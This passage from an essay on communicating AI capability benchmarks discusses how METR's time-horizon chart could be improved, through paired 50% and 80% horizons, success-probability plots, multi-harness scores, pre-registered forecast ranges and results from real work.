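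Health news is an imperfect guide, because people who never read a press release also post the chart. But what happened to METR's caveats in coverage of the chart fits the pattern.

### Would the 80% horizon be a better headline?

Showing the 80% horizon as prominently as the 50% one would give readers a more cautious figure. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and readers who see both can tell that the larger number does not describe dependable work.

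The second figure adds less information than it appears to. METR calculates it from the same curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the model's curve. If all models shared one β, as they do in the curve that predicted best in Barry's tests, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon. His results for Opus 4.6 imply that the fraction is about a fifth. On a log scale, the 80% chart would then be the 50% chart moved down by 2.4 doublings, with exactly the same slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, each task length would arrive about nine months later.

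Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought", meant mainly as a check on the results. He would prefer a more flexible curve that could fit a model's easy and hard tasks separately, but says METR has too few tasks to fit one. Until it has more, some apparent changes in reliability will come from the choice of curve.

Another problem, errors in the human times, affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon. When Barry tried to remove the effect of these errors for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon from METR's curve fell 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% horizons from the different curves also moved much closer together, to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Barry warns against relying on these numbers, but they suggest that neither horizon is clearly more trustworthy.

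The stronger reason for showing both the 50% and 80% horizons is that they are useful for different purposes. A team that can check results automatically may care about the 50% horizon, while one that can't should look at the 80% horizon or an even stricter one. METR would need to print the two numbers together, because otherwise people can choose whichever suits their argument, as happened with GPT-5.

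### Plots that show the chance of success

Nguyen and Fithian propose publishing two diagnostic plots beside the time horizons. One plots how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems against how long it takes people. It would show readers that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. But its difficulty scale has no natural unit, so the plot is more likely to help researchers than newspaper readers.

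The other plot shows each AI system's estimated chance of success on tasks of several lengths, which is closer to what most people want to know. A reader can still find the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, but can also see how a model does on much shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say the advance from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon may look quite small on this plot.

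METR could publish a simpler chart for the public that tracks estimated success rates on one-hour and eight-hour tasks, which are about 71% and 43% for Opus 4.5. People understand a success rate without any explanation of horizons. However, each line would eventually flatten near 100%, and METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid such saturation. METR would still need the long-run chart to show the trend.

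More detail also takes more effort to read. Nguyen and Fithian support their method with evidence that it predicts held-out results better, which doesn't show whether a newcomer would draw better conclusions from the plots. METR could test this cheaply by copying Romano's design: show random groups the current chart, the same chart with a fuller label, or the plot of success rates, then ask each group how often a particular model would complete a one-hour task. The test should include influential readers as well as members of the public. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

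### Scores on more than one harness

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, show that the software around a model (its harness) can matter as much as the model. Publishing results on several harnesses would discourage readers from treating a score as a fixed property of the model. It would also show whether a jump came from better software.

Publishing a model's scores from several harnesses takes more testing, and it lets a company advertise its own best score beside a rival's worst, as OpenAI did in its launch table. Several scores help only if the publisher names one harness as the standard for comparisons and plots every model on it. Results from other harnesses could appear as hollow dots joined to the main one by a line, so that readers don't mistake the difference for progress between models.

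### Forecasts before each result

Publishing a forecast before testing a model would help people judge whether its result was surprising. METR could draw the range that the existing trend predicts for the next leading model, allowing for measurement error. If the new result fell inside that range, readers would see that it was compatible with the existing trend. The first result for Opus 4.5 would have fallen inside such a range.

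This proposal is among the easiest to carry out, because the calculation takes minutes. It would also prevent people from deciding afterwards what they had expected. For example, Ajeya Cotra's published forecast let readers see exactly how far she changed her mind after Opus 4.6.

Readers can over-read a range too. Barry's post includes 20 models from GPT-4 onwards. If METR had published a 95% range for each model, we would expect about one to fall outside its range even if the trend and the ranges were correct. People on social media would probably treat that one as a break in the trend. Two or three misses in a row in the same direction would be better evidence of a break. Greenblatt, for example, changed his view only after a second surprise.

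### Results from real work

None of these changes would show how useful a model is in an ordinary job. Companies would have to publish results from real work to show that, as OpenAI has begun to do. OpenAI's figures differ greatly between types of work, and a single horizon doesn't show those differences.

A company could give every new model the same representative set of past tasks, so that changes in what employees delegate don't distort the trend. It would have to prepare each task so that someone could run it again months later, and keep the solutions out of its training data.

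Outsiders would still depend on what the company was willing to release. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence but could not publish much of it. Success rates for broad types of task should be easier to disclose than the details of a research programme, since they do little to help competitors build a better model. An independent group could draw the sample of tasks and check the scoring, and the company could keep the tasks private.
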